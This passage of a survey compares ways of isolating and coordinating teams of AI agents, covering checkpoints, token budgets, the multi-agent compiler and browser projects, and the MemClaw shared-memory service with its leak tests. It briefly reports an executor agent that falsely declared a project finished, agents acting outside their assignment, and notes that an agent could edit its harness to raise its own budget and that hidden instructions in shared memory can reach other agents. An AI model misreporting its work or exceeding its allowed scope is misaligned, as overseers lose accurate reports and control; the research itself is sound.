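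Saving the state after every step added about 1% to the completion time of nine system administration tasks, and at most 3% to that of software building and database tasks. Complete snapshots added 20% for system administration and 59% for software building. These figures also come from replayed runs, but they include the recorded time spent waiting for the model.

Planarian also lets an agent undo actions without forgetting them, a need that Quine's developer identified. When the agent returns to an earlier state, it keeps its conversation, and Planarian adds a note about the restored state and what happened the last time the agent continued from there.

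This works less well for agents that share a database, because Guo and colleagues assume that nobody else changes the data in the meantime. Suppose agent A lowers a stock count from 10 to 8 and agent B then lowers it to 5. If Planarian undoes A's change by writing back 10, it also erases B's change, which is another form of the lost update in the budget example.

A saved state can also be a bad place to continue from. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) points out that a technically sound checkpoint may contain a document that failed its checks or a plan that is out of date. Likewise, restoring a checkpoint of a program that was leaking memory also restores the leak. After a process is killed for lack of memory, the agent needs both an earlier state and the reason for the kill, or it may run the same command again.

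### What these quotas do not count

Cgroups measure what processes do on the host. An agent waiting for a model's reply does almost nothing there, however expensive the reply is. If an agent is stuck in a loop and sends a 100,000-token context to a cloud model every ten seconds, it sends 864 million tokens a day. At one dollar per million tokens, that costs $864, while the agent's memory and processor use look like those of an idle program. Two agents that keep answering each other, like those in *Agents of Chaos*, also stay within memory and processor limits.

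The count also excludes purchases, paid searches, rented cloud machines and the load on a shared model server. Even on the host, the limit on disk access restricts only how fast a group reads and writes, not how much of the disk it fills.

Quotas also don't prevent harm that takes few resources. Guo and colleagues give the examples of deleting required files, installing the wrong packages and writing wrong values to a database. Each can take less than a second and very little memory. Rashidi cites a study in which agents took actions outside their assignment, without any attacker, at rates of up to 17.1%. Rashidi also notes that OWASP, which publishes security guidance, lists unbounded use of resources and excessive freedom to act as separate risks for language models. Quotas address only the first, so permissions have to limit what an agent may do.

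### Budgets for tokens and money

Since the kernel can't count tokens, the harness or a gateway has to do it. A gateway is a program that forwards requests from several agents to the model.

Enforcing a token budget in the harness takes a few lines of code. Model services normally report how many tokens each reply used. The harness adds them up and stops calling the model when the total reaches the budget. But an agent that can edit its own harness could raise its own budget, and each harness tracks only its own agent.

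A gateway avoids both problems if it runs outside the sandboxes and gives each agent its own placeholder key, as *Tracekit Box* does with other credentials. It can then count each agent's use and refuse requests from one without affecting the others. It can also limit how many requests an agent sends per minute, which protects a shared model server. To enforce a spending limit, it needs the price list, because prices differ between models and many services charge more for output tokens than for input tokens.

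The problem of the two purchasing agents recurs here because the gateway can't determine the length of a reply in advance. For example, a group of agents has 10,000 tokens left, and two of them each send a request that could use 8,000. If the gateway only checks that the budget isn't empty, it forwards both requests, and the group may exceed its budget by up to 6,000 tokens. To prevent this, the gateway has to reserve 8,000 tokens for one request, hold back the other, and return any unused tokens to the budget after the reply.

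Agents that start other agents also need a limit on their combined budget. One of Quine's test jobs grew from one agent to 36. If each new agent received a fresh budget, such a job could use 36 times as much as planned. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a runtime that prevents this when it starts a new agent from a saved checkpoint, by setting aside the new agent's budget from that of the current parent. If the budget were in tokens, a parent with 100,000 that gave 40,000 to a child would have 60,000 left for itself and any further children, so the total would not grow.

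Limits on memory and processor time don't cover money that an agent spends elsewhere, such as on purchases or cloud machines. A spending limit has to be set with the service that charges for them, or in the program that holds the key to that service.

Reaching a token budget halfway through a job may waste the agent's work so far, just as reaching a hard memory limit may. A harness can add a soft limit here too, for example by telling the agent to write down its results at 80% of the budget. If the session record is stored outside the harness, the operator can also raise the budget later and let the agent continue.

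## Coding teams: separate containers with a shared repository, and written handoffs

Agents that write one program together can't work in complete isolation, because their changes must be combined. In early 2026, engineers at Anthropic and at Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, described two attempts to run many coding agents on one project. Both ended up giving each agent its own copy of the code. Anthropic's agents chose their own tasks and exchanged only finished code. Cursor also let its agents organise themselves at first, but later had planning agents hand out tasks and receive a written report on each.

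### Sixteen containers and one repository

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into processor instructions. The compiler had to handle C well enough to build the Linux kernel.

The agents exchanged their work through git, a program that stores a project's files and the history of their changes in a repository. Each recorded state of the project is called a commit. Carlini created one shared repository and made its folder available in all 16 containers. Each agent copied the repository into a private folder, worked and ran tests there, and then pushed (sent) its commits to the shared repository. When an agent finished a task, the harness started a new session with an empty context in a new container. No agent managed the others, and the agents had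 no way to message each other directly.

With this arrangement, a half-finished change in one container can't break the tests in another. Separate containers also limit the damage from accidents. Carlini once saw an agent accidentally end its own loop by running a command that kills every shell it can reach. If all the agents had shared a container, that command could have stopped the whole team.

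The containers still shared the repository's folder, and every agent could write to it, so a faulty agent could have deleted the repository for all of them. A git server that accepts pushes but gives no access to the folder would remove this risk, much as a single owner protected the purchasing agents' budget.

Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents produced about 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000. The compiler builds a working Linux kernel for three kinds of processor and passes 99% of most compiler test suites. It still relies on GCC, an established compiler, for one early stage of starting Linux on x86 processors. Its assembler and linker, which do the last steps of building a program, were unreliable, and the programs it produces run more slowly than those GCC produces with all optimisations off. Jones, in *An LLM generated C compiler*, found that it handled correct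 programs well but was very poor at detecting certain errors, and that at least one of its optimisations did nothing.

### How a file claims a task

To claim a task, an agent added a small text file to a folder called `current_tasks`, for example `parse_if_statement.txt`. Such a lock file tells the other agents to choose something else. Two agents can still try to claim the same task at the same moment:

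| Step | Agent A | Agent B | Latest shared commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | copies commit 7 | copies commit 7 | 7 |
| 2 | adds the lock file in commit 8A | adds the same lock file in commit 8B | 7 |
| 3 | pushes 8A, which git accepts | | 8A |
| 4 | | pushes 8B, which git rejects | 8A |
| 5 | | fetches 8A and finds the task taken | 8A |

By default, git accepts a push only if the new commit builds on the latest one in the shared repository. Agent B's commit builds on commit 7, which is no longer the latest, so git rejects B's push. When B then tries to merge A's commit, git reports a conflict because both agents added a file with the same name but different contents. If the contents were identical, git would combine the two commits without a conflict, and both agents might start work. Each lock file should therefore contain something unique, such as the agent's name.

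This kind of version check performed badly in CoAgent's tests, where a rejected agent had to redo minutes of work. Here an agent makes its claim before it starts work, so it loses only a small file if the claim is rejected.

A lock file stops two agents from doing the same task at once, but it doesn't stop another agent from repeating the task after the lock is removed. *Before the Pull Request* (Sarkar, 2026) measured this in a simulation with 32 agents. Without coordination, 78% of completed tasks repeated work another agent had already finished. Locks alone reduced this to 64%, and locks with a shared record of finished tasks reduced it to zero. The simulated agents were simple programs that picked from a list of abstract tasks, so real coding agents would give different percentages. In Carlini's project, the repository served as the record, since agents could see from the code and tests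 what already worked.

An agent that crashes can also leave its lock in place. Sarkar's coordination system, grite, gives each lock an expiry time that the agent must keep extending while it works. Carlini doesn't mention an expiry time, so a lock file left by a crashed session would presumably have stayed until another agent removed it.

### A commit as a message

In Carlini's set-up, the commits were the messages between agents. A commit has fixed fields for the state of the files, the identifier of the previous commit, the author, the time and a comment. An agent receives other agents' commits only when it asks for them, so its files don't change while it is testing, but they gradually go out of date.

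Git computes a commit's identifier from its contents with a hash function, which turns any amount of data into a short string. In practice, nobody can find different contents that produce the same identifier as an existing commit. If an agent changes one character in an old commit, that commit gets a new identifier, and so does every later commit, because each one includes the identifier of the commit before it. The other agents have copies of the original history, so git shows them a mismatch the next time they fetch.

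The identifier protects the contents but doesn't prove who wrote them, because the author's name is ordinary text that an agent can set to anything. A digital signature would prove authorship. Sarkar offers signatures in grite, which also identifies each log entry by a hash.

Git also doesn't check whether the code in a commit works, but a program can compile the code and run tests on it. Carlini added an automatic check of this kind near the end of the project, when new features had begun to break old ones frequently. This is a stronger check than was possible for the messages in IsolateGPT, where a program could verify only the type of each field. No such test exists for the comments and progress notes in a repository, which are free text that other agents read.

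### Merging the work of 16 agents

Before pushing finished work, an agent had to fetch the others' changes and merge them with its own. Git merges changes automatically when they are in different places. If two agents have changed the same lines, git reports a conflict, and someone has to decide what the lines should be. Carlini writes that conflicts were frequent and that Claude could resolve them, but doesn't give a number.

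*Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026) replayed 5,936 merges of changes to overlapping source files in other projects, and 21.1% produced a conflict. In 76.2% of the 1,469 conflicting passages it examined more closely, the project had kept one side's version or both versions.

A merge without conflicts can still break the program. For example, one agent might rename a function while another adds a call to it under the old name in a different file. Git merges both changes without reporting a conflict, but the program no longer compiles. *Claim Plane* (2026) points out that separate copies generally keep agents' files apart but don't make their changes compatible. It proposes that agents declare what they plan to change, so that a program can detect incompatible plans before any agent writes code.

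### Fresh agents and a bug that stopped all 16

Each new session started without any memory of the project. With nearly 2,000 sessions across 16 agents, each agent started afresh about 125 times on average. Carlini reports that they spent significant time getting oriented, especially once the project was large. To reduce that time, Carlini instructed agents to keep detailed progress notes in the repository and update them often. Carlini also limited test output to a few lines and sent the rest to a log file.

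Fresh starts can help too. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) compares two ways of continuing code that a single agent had worked on for 8 to 12 hours. One run resumed the old conversation, while the other started with an empty context and cleared it every three hours. The fresh sessions were ahead during the first hour in all six comparisons, but the final scores were close in five. In the sixth, the resumed agent kept working on the one open item in its notes and was still passing the same tests six hours later. Carlini's fresh starts may therefore have made up for some of the time they took.

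The most serious problem came when the agents started compiling the Linux kernel. Until then, the tests had given them hundreds of separate failures to choose from. But the kernel either worked or didn't, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote each other's fixes. Private copies couldn't prevent this. Git keeps the old versions in its history, but an agent resolving a conflict can still choose its own version and drop the other agent's.

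Carlini solved the problem with a new test that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the new compiler. If the kernel worked, the selected files were not the problem. If it failed, the agent could switch some of them back to GCC to narrow down the cause. Each agent could then fix a different bug in different files. Some bugs appeared only when the new compiler handled two particular files together, and the agents had to search further to find those pairs.

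This method requires a working compiler to compare with, which most new software projects don't have. Developers can still divide such a project by grouping closely connected files. Yang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *When Parallelism Pays Off*, gave each group to a single agent and got better and cheaper results than when they distributed the work file by file.

### Cursor's shared coordination file

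Cursor's agents had trouble earlier, when dividing up the work. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin, January 2026) describes a project to build a web browser from scratch. In the first multi-agent design, all the agents had the same role and shared one file that listed what each was doing. An agent had to lock the file, claim a task, update the list and release the lock.

Some agents held the lock too long or never released it. Others crashed while holding it, tried to take it when they already had it, or changed the file without taking it. Further instructions didn't help. Even when the agents used the lock correctly, they spent most of their time waiting, and twenty agents achieved about as much as two or three. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* (February 2026) gives the equivalent as one to three agents.

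Suppose a task takes an agent ten minutes, and the agent holds a shared lock for four of them. The lock then allows at most 15 tasks an hour, no matter how many agents are waiting. One agent alone completes 6 tasks an hour, so twenty agents can do at most the work of two and a half.

Carlini's agents also used locks, but each lock covered one task. An agent that held a lock for an hour delayed only agents trying to take the same task, whereas Cursor's agents all needed the same file.

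Cursor's second attempt also used a version check (optimistic concurrency control). Agents could read the file without a lock, but a write failed if the file had changed since the agent last read it. No agent had to wait for a lock, and a crashed agent couldn't block the others. Lin found this simpler and more robust.

A third method is to accept both writes and combine them. In one of Sarkar's tests, two agents each change a task's title and add a different label. A tracker that saves the whole record keeps only one agent's version, so the other agent's label is lost. Grite keeps both labels and the later title. Combining writes works for lists, but two agents that claim the same task still need a rule for who gets it.

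Version checks protected Cursor's file but didn't improve how the agents chose their work. Since no agent was responsible for the whole project, the agents avoided hard tasks and made small, safe changes. As a result, the project went long periods without progress.

Carlini's team had no agent in charge either, and it produced a working compiler. Carlini gave some agents special jobs, such as merging duplicate code, making the compiler faster or writing documentation, but none directed the others. The team probably did better partly because Carlini's tests gave the agents a long list of separate failures, so the next useful task was usually obvious. The two teams also used different models. Cursor's experience is therefore a warning about open-ended projects, but it doesn't show that teams without a leader fail in general.

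### Planners, workers and handoffs

Lin then tried several ways of giving the agents different roles. In the first version, a planner wrote a plan, an executor assigned tasks to workers, and a judge decided whether another round was necessary. Each round took as long as its slowest worker. In the next version, a single executor planned, assigned tasks, reviewed code and merged the results. It began to pause for no reason, do the workers' jobs itself and report that the project was finished when it wasn't. Lin concluded that the executor had too many jobs at once.

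The final design has two roles. A planner is responsible for the whole project or one part of it. It writes tasks but no code, and it can start more planners for smaller parts. A worker takes one task, works on its own copy of the repository and doesn't communicate with other workers.

When a worker finishes, it writes a single handoff, which the harness delivers to the planner that requested the task. The handoff describes what the worker did, where it departed from the task, what it discovered and any remaining concerns. For example, a worker that has repaired table layout might add that the font code returns wrong widths. The planner can turn that into a new task, even if it had considered its part of the project finished. The worker's code goes into the shared repository separately.

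Handoffs let a planner follow hundreds of tasks without reading everything the workers read. But they are free text, and no program checks whether they are true. A discovery that affects several workers also has to go through a planner before it reaches them, as with Red Hat's supervisor.

At one stage, an extra agent checked and merged every worker's work. Hundreds of workers had to wait for it, so Lin removed it and let them push their own changes.

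This system ran for about a week without intervention and wrote more than a million lines of code in about 1,000 files. It made 10 million tool calls and reached about 1,000 commits an hour at its peak. In the interview *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026), Lin said that about 2,000 agents ran at the busiest time, about 300 on each machine. The whole project had nearly 30,000 commits, so the average for the week can't have been much above 180 an hour.

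### Separate copies on one machine

Cursor's workers had separate copies of the code, but each group ran on one large machine, and Lin doesn't describe a container for each worker. The agents therefore competed for the machine's resources. After Lin limited their memory use, the disk became the bottleneck, because hundreds of agents were compiling the same large project and reading and writing many gigabytes per second. Locks in Git and Cargo, Rust's build tool, also slowed the agents down, though they are harmless when only one developer is working.

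Lin points out that giving each agent its own machine would solve this, but most of the files in the copies are identical. Lin suggests storing one version of each file and copying it only when an agent changes it. Dividing the browser into many independent packages meant that the agents spent far less time compiling and the system worked several times as fast.

Lin also gave up some correctness for speed. When every commit had to be free of errors, one small mistake could stop the whole system, because many agents tried to fix it at once and got in each other's way. Lin therefore allowed small errors, expecting another agent to fix them soon. By Lin's account, the number of errors stayed roughly constant, but the code needs a final pass before anyone uses it.

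This policy may partly explain a criticism of the project. Two days after Cursor's first post, *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (embedding-shapes, 2026) reported that the browser didn't compile and that none of the last 100 commits compiled cleanly. A week later, Lin showed Willison the browser loading GitHub, Wikipedia and CNN. The pages were usable but slow, and JavaScript was switched off. So the agents produced a browser that partly worked, but outsiders couldn't rely on any given version of the code to run.

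The critic then built a browser with a single agent. According to Willison (2026), in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, the browser took three days and 20,000 lines of code and could display styled web pages. A person guided the agent throughout, and the two browsers have different features. Still, the result shows that Cursor's million lines of code are a poor measure of what its extra agents contributed.

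### When workers merge their own changes

In January, Lin wrote that workers could handle merge conflicts themselves, but a later experiment changed that view. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (2026), Lin had the old system and a new one rebuild the database program SQLite from its 835-page manual, with the same models and time limit.

With one of the models, Grok 4.5, the old system made 68,000 commits in two hours and ran into more than 70,000 conflicts before Lin paused it. A single file had 7,771 conflicts involving 1,173 agents. The new system made about one seventieth as many commits in the same time and had fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours. Planners in the old system had also unknowingly duplicated each other's work, leaving the project with three separate packages for SQL, the database's query language.

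Lin now found that workers were bad at merging. To resolve a conflict, a worker has to understand what the other agent was trying to do, but workers either overwrote the other agent's change or abandoned their own. In the new system, a separate agent with no stake in either change resolves conflicts. It has a narrower job than the agent Lin had removed earlier, because it acts only when two changes conflict. Workers can also report files that have grown too large, and the system then blocks further changes until another agent has split them up.

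Lin's new system also shares more information than the old one, although its agents work on separate copies of the code. Planners record design decisions in shared documents, and the code refers to these documents in a way the compiler can check. The agents also maintain a short guide to the lessons they all need, which the harness puts into every new agent's context.

After four hours, the new system passed between 73% and 85% of the SQLite tests, depending on the models, and the old one between 11% and 77%. The new system eventually passed all the tests with every choice of models. With Fable 5 as planner and Composer 2.5 as worker, the old system eventually passed them all too, but it needed 64,305 lines of code, compared with 9,908 for the new one. Lin changed the merging, planning, reviewing and storage of code all at once, so the experiment doesn't show how much each change contributed.

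### One container for a whole team

Sharing a container can be better when agents need the results of each other's work on the machine itself. David and Gervais (2025), in *Multi-Agent Penetration Testing AI for the Web*, built MAPTA, which looks for security flaws in web applications by attacking test copies of them. A coordinating agent plans the attack and can give parts of it to other agents, and a validation agent tries to confirm each flaw by exploiting it. Each agent has its own context, but all the agents on a job share a container.

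One reason for sharing a container is that security testing requires many tools, which the system then has to install only once per job. Agents can also reuse what earlier ones have found, such as a saved login to the application or lists of passwords and addresses. With separate containers, the system would have to copy all of this between them or repeat the work. Each agent still has its own context, so the long output of its tools doesn't reach the others.

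MAPTA still gives each job its own container, which receives only that job's credentials and is deleted afterwards. The agents within a job share that container, so one that damages it or runs hostile code from the application affects all the others. The validation agent works there too, so an attack might succeed only because an earlier agent left behind a login or file. Repeating the attack in a new container would rule this out.

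The case for sharing a container rests on the reasoning behind the design, because David and Gervais don't measure how much time or money it saves. Their main benchmark, in which MAPTA solved 76.9% of 104 challenges, used a single agent. They ran the full team only on ten open-source applications, where it found 19 flaws in six of them at an average cost of $3.67 per application.

### Separate folders and a shared folder compared

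Anthropic's and Cursor's reports also can't show how much the separate copies helped. Carlini didn't run the same project with one agent or with 16 agents in one folder. The model clearly mattered, since earlier Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Cursor changed the roles, instructions and sometimes the models between designs, and gives few measurements for the designs it abandoned. Both companies also sell coding agents.

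Geng and Neubig (2026), in *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*, did make the comparison on a smaller scale. They ran a manager with two or four programming agents in two ways. In one, all the agents shared a folder, and the manager told them to work on different files and stay out of each other's way. In the other, each programming agent had its own git worktree, an additional working folder with its own version of the files. When an agent finished, it made a commit and the manager merged it. The scores, in percent, are for Claude Sonnet 4.5:

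| Task | One agent | Team in one folder | Team with separate worktrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing Python libraries | 53.1 | 56.1 | 59.1 |
| Reproducing research papers | 57.2 | 55.5 | 63.3 |

For the libraries, the manager could see from the existing files how to divide the work, and even the team sharing one folder did better than a single agent. The research papers came with no such structure. On those, the team sharing one folder did slightly worse than a single agent, and the team with separate worktrees did best. Instructions to stay apart therefore seem to work less well than separate worktrees, especially when nobody knows in advance which files the work will involve.

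The differences are only a few points, and the model is now old. The teams with worktrees also took longer than the single agent and cost about two to four times as much, so this evidence supports using separation to improve the code, but not to save time or money.

Lyu, Yin and Zhang tested newer models, but only with teams that shared a container and a folder. On randomly chosen tasks, these teams passed about 1 to 5 percentage points more of the tests than a single agent, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. In longer runs, 2 of 30 teams ended with a program that didn't build, compared with none of 38 single agents. The study can't show whether separate folders would have prevented those two failures.

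Worktrees separate agents less than Carlini's containers did. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) explains that all worktrees of a project share one repository folder and some settings. On most systems, if a user permanently approves a command in one worktree, the approval applies in all of them. The agents can still compete for the machine's memory and disk.

Agent teams in Anthropic's Claude Code "don't isolate teammates in worktrees" by default, according to its documentation, and Anthropic advises users to give each agent different files. For work on the same file, or work with many dependencies, it recommends a single session or helper agents that report back to that session.

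## MemClaw: keeping a shared memory and governing access to it

Private copies work well for source code because git can merge them and a test suite can check the result. They work less well for facts that have one correct value at a time, such as a customer's address or a product's price, because every change has to reach every agent's copy. MemClaw, a commercial memory service for teams of agents, keeps such facts in one store and controls which agents can read and change them.

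### Why agents might share their memory

Suppose a support agent learns that a customer has moved. If agents can only send messages, it has to work out which other agents use the address and tell each of them. An agent that starts the next day gets the new address only if someone sends it. With a shared store, the support agent changes one entry, and any agent that later looks up the address gets the new one. Lyu and colleagues add that much of what agents work on, such as production databases and live clusters, can't be copied for each agent.

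*Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) tested pairs of agents that depended on each other's work. Pairs of GPT-6 Astra agents succeeded in 49 of 50 test worlds with a common store, and in none when each agent had the same commands but a private store. A second implementation gave 47 successes with the common store and none with private stores. Access to a common store wasn't enough on its own. Astra pairs succeeded in at most 1 of 50 worlds when their instructions described the store differently. Pairs of Claude Sonnet 5 agents, which rarely wrote anything down, also succeeded in at most 1. The experiment doesn't show whether messages would have worked as well as the common store.

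*CoMemBench* (2026) comes closer to that comparison. Agents that exchanged only declared handoffs completed none of the benchmark's repository coding tasks, while agents that shared their full context completed 16%. But full sharing also gave agents information they shouldn't have had, and the score for isolation between agents fell from 89.4 to 71.9.

When a value in a shared store changes, agents that have already read it still have the old value in their contexts. Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, tested how this affects answers by changing files right after an agent had read them. Agents answered 15 to 24 of 40 questions correctly, depending on the model. Notifying them that a file had changed raised this to between 23 and 31. All three models answered all 40 correctly with Concord, a system that updates the old text in the agent's context or makes the agent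 read the file again. A shared store therefore works best if agents look facts up again just before acting on them, or if the harness refreshes the context.

### The blackboard compared with direct messages

A blackboard is a shared workspace where agents post requests and partial results for any other agent to read. The idea goes back to Hearsay-II, a speech recognition program described in 1980, in which specialist modules monitored a shared record and added to it when they could. *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture* (2025) applies the idea to language models. Its agents communicate only through the board, and one of them looks for contradictions between posts.

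Salemi, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Blackboard System for Information Discovery in Data Science*, compared a board with direct calls. A main agent had to answer questions using a large, unsorted collection of files. Each helper agent had studied one group of files in advance, and another helper could search the web. In one version, the main agent picked a helper by name and gave it a task. In the other, it posted a request on the board, and every helper decided for itself whether to respond. The table gives the average score on three benchmarks:

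| Model | Direct calls | Blackboard |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | 5.0% | 7.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.5% | 16.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Claude 4 Opus | 27.6% | 31.4% |

With a board, the main agent doesn't need to know which helper has which files. One question concerned patients' ages and a particular protein score, which were in different files. The main agent found both files through the board and gave the correct answer, 60. With direct calls, it used a similar score from the wrong file and answered 74.

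The board cost 1.8 times as much per question, so part of the gain may come from the helpers' extra work on each request. The helpers sent their replies to a separate board that only the main agent could read, so that they wouldn't influence each other. The experiment is therefore better evidence for broadcasting requests than for a workspace where every agent reads everything.

In *Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), agents did worse with a shared store that all of them could read and write than with direct messages. Each agent held part of the data for a problem, such as finding the largest number in a long list, and all of them had to reach the same answer. The researchers ran 30 tasks with 2 to 100 agents and changed only the model and the channel. DeepSeek-V3.1 succeeded in 38.9% of cases with direct messages, 40.4% with broadcasts and 31.5% with a shared file store. The other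 two models' success rates were 4.3 and 1.0 percentage points lower with the store than with direct messages.

The store delivered about as much information as broadcasting did, so Liu, Yang and colleagues think the agents had trouble reasoning about shared state. Also, if two agents wrote to the same file, the later version replaced the earlier one. The store did much better than direct messages on one task, in which DeepSeek agents had to balance a workload among themselves. They succeeded in 63% of cases with the store and 3% with direct messages. That task depends on a common view of who is doing what, but the figures come from only six runs per channel.

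### Four ways a shared memory fails

*Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues, 2026) describes four failures of shared memory and the controls that MemClaw uses against them. Three of the five authors work at Caura, which operates MemClaw, so the paper is a company's evaluation of its own product. The other two work at Ben-Gurion University. PyPI, the main index of Python software, now lists MemClaw under the name Caura.

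| Failure | Example | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised leakage: an agent reads a memory it has no right to | a support agent finds billing notes intended for finance | scope: each memory has a setting for who may read it |
| Stale propagation: a change doesn't reach the agents that need it | an agent sends a parcel to a customer's old address | propagation: rules determine how new facts reach other agents |
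| Persisting contradictions: conflicting memories stay in use together | a search returns two incompatible preferences for the same user | time: a newer memory replaces the one it contradicts |
| Lost provenance: nobody can trace a memory to its origin | an agent finds a discount rule with no author or date | provenance: the store records the writer, the source and any earlier memories it came from |

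Ordinary memory search is vulnerable to all four because it selects entries by how similar in meaning they are to the question. Billing notes can closely match a support agent's question even if the agent isn't allowed to see them.

### One memory and two readers

In MemClaw, a tenant is a customer organisation and a fleet is a group of that organisation's agents. Suppose a company has a finance fleet and a support fleet, and a finance agent learns that one of its customers disputes invoice 88.

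1. The finance agent sends MemClaw a write request. It contains the text of the memory, its scope (here the finance fleet) and, if the agent chooses, the same fact in three fields: a subject (invoice 88), a property (status) and a value (disputed).
2. MemClaw works out who the agent is from its key and discards any identity that the agent has put in the request. An agent with its own key therefore can't write under another agent's name.
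3. Another finance agent asks which invoices are in dispute. MemClaw finds memories with a similar meaning, removes those the agent may not read and those that newer ones have replaced, adds information about their origin and returns the best matches.
4. A support agent asks the same question. The memory is a good match, but MemClaw should remove it because the agent belongs to another fleet. If the agent has the memory's identifier and requests it directly, it should get the answer "not found", which doesn't reveal that the memory exists.

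Each agent also has a trust level. At level 0 it can only read, at level 1 it can write within its own fleet, at level 2 it can read other fleets' memories, and at level 3 it can write to them. A support agent at level 2 could therefore read about the invoice.

When the customer pays, an agent writes a new memory with the same subject and property but the value "paid". MemClaw then marks the old memory as outdated and links the two. This works only for properties that MemClaw treats as having one value at a time.

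### What ArgusFleet found on the live service

Margalit and colleagues tested these controls with ArgusFleet, an open-source program that sends requests to MemClaw as a customer's agents would. They ran it on the live service on 30 May 2026, using one new customer account.

**Scope.** ArgusFleet set up four fleets of six agents. One agent in each fleet stored two secrets, one for its fleet and one for itself. All 24 agents then searched for all eight secrets. Of these 192 searches, 164 were by agents not entitled to the secret, and MemClaw returned it in 72 of them (44%). It failed to return the secret in 4 of the 28 searches by agents that were entitled to it.

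*AI memory is a distributed-systems problem* (2026), the MemClaw operator's summary of the paper, describes search as enforcing the full scope rules. That description doesn't fit these figures. At most 20 of the 72 leaks can have been within a fleet, so at least 52 crossed between fleets.

Direct requests had a different fault, which let an agent at trust level 1 read another fleet's memory if it had the identifier. MemClaw had identified the agent correctly, but the code for direct requests checked only which customer the agent belonged to. The operator fixed this the day after Margalit and colleagues reported it. In a new test, agents at level 1 got none of the 36 memories they requested from other fleets, and agents at level 2 got all 36. The paper does not report a fix for search.

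ArgusFleet wrote 200 pairs of contradictory statements, such as two different regions for the same service. In the 90 pairs where MemClaw accepted both statements, it always marked the older one as outdated within about six seconds. But it rejected 206 of the 400 writes as duplicates before checking them for contradictions, so it detected only 49% of the contradictions overall.

The duplicate check compares wording, and contradictory statements often differ by a single word. If an agent has stored "The billing database runs in Frankfurt" and another then writes "The billing database runs in Dublin", MemClaw may reject the correction and keep the old location. The rejected agent receives an error, so its harness could try again with different wording. Some of the rejections occurred because the test sentences were too similar, so the rate in ordinary use could be lower. Margalit and colleagues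 propose checking for contradictions first whenever a write includes the three fields.

**Provenance.** ArgusFleet wrote 50 chains of four memories, each linked to the one before, such as an observation, a hypothesis, a repair and a check that the repair worked. It traced all 50 back to the start and found the correct writer at every step. Because ArgusFleet supplied the links itself, the test shows that MemClaw keeps them, but not that agents will record where their information came from. ArgusFleet had to stay below MemClaw's limit of ten writes per second for each customer, because earlier, faster runs had lost parts of some chains.

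In the propagation test, one agent wrote 40 facts for its fleet. Three agents in the same fleet searched for each fact and found it in 117 of 120 cases. The other three searches probably failed because the facts ranked too low in the results. Two agents from outside the fleet found none of the facts in 80 searches. That result is hard to reconcile with the 44% leak rate in the scope test, so it is only weak evidence that search is safe.

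In a separate test with eight facts, the first search after each write found the new fact, typically within 0.83 seconds. The writer has to wait, however, because MemClaw processes a memory before confirming the write. In the contradiction test, writes typically took 1.8 seconds, but the slowest 1% took more than 19 seconds.

The tests used only one customer account, so they can't show whether MemClaw keeps different customers' data apart. They also didn't compare MemClaw with another memory system, or with agents that exchange the same facts as messages.

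### Separate agents with a shared store

Margalit and colleagues present governed memory as an answer to the limits of memory built for a single agent. MemClaw's agents can still be separated, because they don't have to share a machine, a process or a context. Each can run in its own container, with a network rule that lets it reach the memory store. The agents then share the store, much as the agents in the coding teams shared the git repository.

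Agents access the shared memory through structured requests. A program can check the scope, the identity and the three fields of a memory, but the memory's text is free-form, like the text in IsolateGPT's messages. An instruction hidden in that text can enter the context of any agent that retrieves the memory.

Tighter rules for writes may also help agents complete their tasks. *PatchBoard* (2026) compared three kinds of shared workspace on a benchmark of simulated household tasks. Agents solved the most tasks when a program checked each change against a fixed format and rules about who could change what. They solved fewer with a plain blackboard or a structured one without these checks.

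MemClaw's store can't fully replace the process that owned the purchasing agents' budget. That process checked the balance and subtracted from it in one request. MemClaw's time control only determines which of two stored values is current, so it could still keep a balance that an agent had calculated from an outdated one.

Containers and governed memory therefore protect different things, and each depends on the other. A container can't stop an agent from reading too much through the store, and the store's rules are of little use if one agent can take another's key from a shared folder. ArgusFleet also used a key for the whole customer account to request the eight secrets directly, on behalf of each agent in turn. It received the secret in all 164 cases where the simulated agent had no right to it. Account-wide keys have this access by design, so an operator who gives one to every agent removes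 the separation between fleets.

### What a false entry can do

An agent with the right key can store something false by mistake. MemClaw's controls determine who wrote it, who may read it and whether it is the latest version, but not whether it is true. If the false memory contradicts an older, correct one, the time control may replace the correct one.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, measured how often an agent repeats false claims from a shared store. In each run, six agents received information from different sources, some of it false, and wrote claims to the store over six rounds, with no attacker involved. Another agent then answered a question using only the store. When the store held one false claim and nothing to contradict it, this agent repeated the claim in 97% to 99% of cases, depending on the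 model. When the store also held a true claim, the agent gave only the false answer in 15% of cases and both answers in another 29%.

These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the answering agent had no other source. When the store was empty, it always declined to answer, so the models were relying on the store rather than inventing answers.

Li, Wang and colleagues also tried to keep false claims out:

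- A rule that required two independent sources admitted 12% to 31% of the false claims but only 5% to 13% of the true ones.
- Removing duplicates, as the memory product Mem0 does, made the store smaller but hardly more accurate.
- Accepting only claims from sources labelled as authoritative worked best. The answering agent then gave the false answer in 6% to 9% of cases, compared with 22% to 47% under the other rules that still let it answer questions. But when a reworded false claim carried the label of an official register, it gave the false answer in 70% of cases.

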